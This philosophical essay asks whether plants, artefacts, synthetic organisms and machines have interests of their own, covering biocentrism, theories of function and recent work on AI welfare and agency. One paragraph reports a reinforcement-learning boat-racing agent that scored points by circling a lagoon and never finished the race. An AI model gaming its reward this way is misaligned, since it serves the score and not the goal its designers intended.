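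Feinberg is less convincing when he says that human interests assign plants their functions. Roots took up water for trees long before there were people, and the selection account and the organisational account can both explain this function without mentioning us. In his best example, a gardener removes dead flowers before they form seeds, so that the plant produces more flowers. We say the plant is flourishing, although the gardener has thwarted its tendency to produce seeds, and Feinberg concludes that the interest that flourishes is ours. But we can say the gardener thwarted this tendency only because we can identify it independently of what the gardener wants. This is evidence that plants have ends of their own, though not that they have interests.

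Feinberg thinks someone can be harmed without feeling it. He says that spreading lies about a man injures him, even if it happens in a distant part of the country and he never finds out, because he has an interest in his reputation. This leaves open whether something with wants but no feelings at all could have interests. Feinberg may not have considered this possibility, since he also mentions that trees can't know pleasure or pain.

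### Can something have a good without wanting it?

Biocentrists hold that every living thing counts morally, including those that feel nothing. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1978 that plants' tendencies to maintain and heal themselves make it hard to deny that they have interests. Paul Taylor (not the Taylor who criticised Rosenblueth and colleagues) developed the position in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He described each organism as a goal-directed centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way. We can find out what is good for an oak by studying how oaks live, even if the oak doesn't care.

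Like Vehkavaara, Paul Taylor doesn't require an organism to represent its good. But he didn't think that having a good of its own was enough to make something matter morally. To argue that organisms do matter morally, he added that we should see humans as members of a community of life in which no species is inherently superior to the others. A critic can therefore accept that an oak has a good of its own and still reject Taylor's ethics.

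Gary Varner argued in 1998 that wants can't account for all interests, even in people. Sailors on long voyages used to die of scurvy before anyone had heard of vitamin C. They had an interest in getting vitamin C, although they couldn't have wanted it under that description. Varner explained such interests by biological functions, which he based on natural selection.

Feinberg could reply that the sailors wanted to stay healthy and that vitamin C was a means to this, which seems right. The example shows that we can have an interest in something we have never heard of, but it doesn't show that an organism without wants can have interests. A tree doesn't want to be healthy, so water can't be a means to anything it wants.

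Joseph Moore, writing on Oxford's practical ethics blog, thinks the burden of proof is on those who restrict interests to beings that can feel. The philosopher Peter Singer does this, and Moore finds it as arbitrary as the preference for our own species that Singer attacks. Moore has a point if the question is whether anything can be good for a plant. But the restriction is much less arbitrary if the question is whose interests give us reasons to act, because being able to suffer makes an obvious difference to how we should treat something. Showing that drought is bad for plants doesn't answer this objection.

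Nicholas Agar tried to bring plants and animals under one account in *Life's Intrinsic Value* (2001). He attributed simple goals to organisms, which he called "biopreferences", and connected their value with simple representational states. In his account, an organism's representations come first and help to explain why its goals matter, which reverses the order that Bickhard and Vehkavaara defend. The two orders don't strictly conflict, because Agar wants to explain moral value while Bickhard wants to explain representation. A bacterium's stake in surviving could help to explain its representations, which could then help to explain why it mattered morally. But the second step needs its own argument, because if minimal representation were enough for moral value, even a thermostat would have some moral value on Vehkavaara's view.

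### If trees have interests, do knives?

If a tree has interests because its parts have functions, then a chef's knife seems to have interests too, since its blade is curved for rocking back and forth and its edge is sharp for fine cuts. Moosavi uses this example in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* to explain what philosophers call the problem of scope. We say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, but we usually mean only that it will keep cutting well.

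Varner answered that organisms, unlike knives, come from natural selection. But it isn't clear why that should affect whether something can benefit. Natural selection may not even be limited to living things. The philosopher Mark Bedau has argued that clay crystals, which nobody thinks have interests, could meet the conditions for it, since they replicate and some kinds do so more successfully than others.

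Paul Taylor argued that a machine's goals derive from the people who make and use it, while an organism's goals are its own. Synthetic biology makes this distinction harder to maintain, because biologists can now design organisms much as engineers design machines. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, says that such organisms force us to reconsider a "central dogma" of environmental ethics, which is that organisms have interests we should consider and artefacts don't.

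In 2013 Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, examined two ways in which a machine's goals might derive from people. First, people make machines to use them. But people also breed sheep to use them, and breaking a sheep's leg is still bad for the sheep. Second, we have to mention people's intentions to explain a machine's goals. But we may also have to mention a mother's intentions to explain why her daughter wants to be a violinist, and the ambition is still the daughter's.

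Both replies are good, but their examples involve creatures with minds. The sheep would feel the broken leg, and the daughter wants to play the violin. The examples show that a creature doesn't lose the interests it has for other reasons just because it originated in someone else's plans, but they don't show that a knife has any interests.

Basl and Sandler reach that conclusion from the selection account. On their view, an organism without feelings has ends because selection preserved its parts for what they did, and whatever promotes those ends is good for it. Designers choose a knife's parts for what the parts do, so a knife also has a good of its own. Basl and Sandler accept this result as the best solution to the puzzle about synthetic organisms.

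They can accept it because they don't think that having a good of one's own is enough to count morally. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl went further and argued that interests of this kind don't matter morally at all. He adapted a thought experiment in which the last man on Earth must decide whether to wipe out all remaining life before he dies. In Basl's version, the last woman on Earth must decide whether to destroy the remaining artefacts, and she seems to do nothing wrong if she destroys them. If trees have the same kind of interests as artefacts, then the interests of trees don't count either, and the biocentrists are mistaken.

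Moosavi replies that the thought experiment fits two explanations equally well. The woman may be free to smash her phone because its interests don't matter, or because it has none. If it has none, nothing follows about trees. Basl's argument therefore fails unless he can show independently that phones have interests, and his only reason for thinking they do is the selection account. Many people also feel that it would be worse to burn the last forest than to smash the last phones. Basl can attribute this to the forest's beauty or the character of someone who would burn it, but not to the trees' interests.

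### Who benefits?

Moosavi thinks Basl starts from the wrong theory of function. Facts about what selection favoured in the past don't imply that anything is good for anyone now. She takes an example from Bedau, in which a stick floating down a river comes up against a rock and creates a backwash that keeps it pinned there. The stick stays there because of what it does, but it doesn't benefit from staying.

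She says that the example counts equally against the organisational account. Bickhard could reply that the stick doesn't depend on the backwash, since it would still be a stick if it floated away. But the arrangement of stick, rock and backwash lasts only while water flows through it, and the stick's position helps to maintain the arrangement. Vehkavaara would probably have to attribute a self-interest to it, as he does to a tornado, though in both cases only in a very thin sense.

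Moosavi prefers a theory on which every function requires a beneficiary. A car transports people and pollutes the air, but only transport is its function, because that is what we want from it. We are the beneficiaries, so the car needs no interests of its own. A heart's pumping benefits the animal it belongs to. Many of an organism's functions have no beneficiary outside it, so the organism itself must benefit. A Merino sheep grows long wool for our sake, but its legs and heart would have their functions even if we had no use for sheep.

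This excludes knives and includes trees, as the biocentrists wanted. The argument is weaker for some social insects, because everything in a sterile worker bee arguably benefits the colony in the end. Moosavi acknowledges that she can't use functions to discover which things have interests, because calling something a function already assumes that something can benefit. She also assumes a theory of function that many philosophers of biology reject.

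Moosavi's theory also reverses the order of Vehkavaara's, which starts with function and derives self-interest from it. He can keep his order if "functional for a flame" means only that something helps the flame last. But then he can't also conclude that lasting benefits the flame in the sense that matters to Moosavi. This thin sense of function is enough to define representation without circularity, but it doesn't tell us how to treat anything.

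### Do machines have anything at stake?

By Vehkavaara's test, a system has an interest of its own only if its existence depends on what it does. A thermostat fails this test, and so does a factory robot that someone can switch off for a year and use again. A robot vacuum cleaner has only assigned goals, like the weather station that has to keep its battery warm. It will stop if it doesn't return to its dock to recharge, but a flat battery leaves it intact, and its owner can carry it to the dock.

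The case is harder if the robot keeps everything it has learned in a memory that needs constant power, so that a flat battery erases it. The pattern in its memory then lasts only while energy flows, and the robot's trips to the dock help maintain that flow. This fits the definition of natural self-interest about as well as a candle flame does. Vehkavaara couldn't exclude the robot on the grounds that people built it, since people also make and light candles. But the robot's interest would give us no more reason to recharge it than a flame's interest gives us to shelter the flame from the wind.

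Training might give a machine goals in a more demanding sense. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with the right answers attached. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out and receives a score for the results. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. Both kinds of program learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning depends on what an output is useful for. A program that labels photographs learns to label each one better, and its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. A program that learns a board game can give up a piece to reach a position it can win from.

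The goals that a program acquires in this way can differ from the ones its designers had in mind. In 2016 OpenAI described a program trained on a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting targets that earned points, and didn't finish the race. Nobody had assigned the program the goal of circling a lagoon, so "assigned goal" doesn't describe this behaviour very well. But it doesn't follow that hitting a target was good for the program.

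Some writers on the welfare of AI systems argue that agency could be enough for interests. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including Butlin, treats consciousness and robust agency as two separate routes by which an AI system might matter morally. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, argues that some programs that use a language model to plan and act have beliefs and desires, and may therefore have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious. Feinberg had left this possibility open. If lies can injure a man who never hears of them, because they go against what he wants, then perhaps things can go badly for a program that wants something and feels nothing. But the man can feel other things, and his wants may matter only because of this.

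By contrast, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and in particular on how living things continually regulate and rebuild themselves. If so, self-maintenance would matter morally, but only because feeling requires it. Bacteria also maintain themselves, so self-maintenance couldn't be sufficient for feeling.

These criteria give different results for a program trained by reinforcement learning and a robot that follows a fixed rule to recharge when its battery is low.

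| What the machine needs | Trained program | Recharging robot |
|---|---|---|
| Its existence depends on its own activity (Vehkavaara) | No, because its stored settings last without being used | No, unless a flat battery destroys something |
| Someone selected its parts for what they do (Basl and Sandler) | Yes, but Basl denies that this matters morally | Yes, with the same reservation |
| It has beliefs and desires (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) | Possibly, if it plans and acts on what it has learned about its surroundings | No, because its rule is only a switch |
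| It is alive, as feeling may require (Seth) | No | No |

If agency is what matters, the case for moral consideration is stronger for the trained program than for the recharging robot, even though the robot looks more like an organism because it has to find energy. Training the robot to plan its own routes might change this, but giving it a bigger battery or a faster route to the dock wouldn't.
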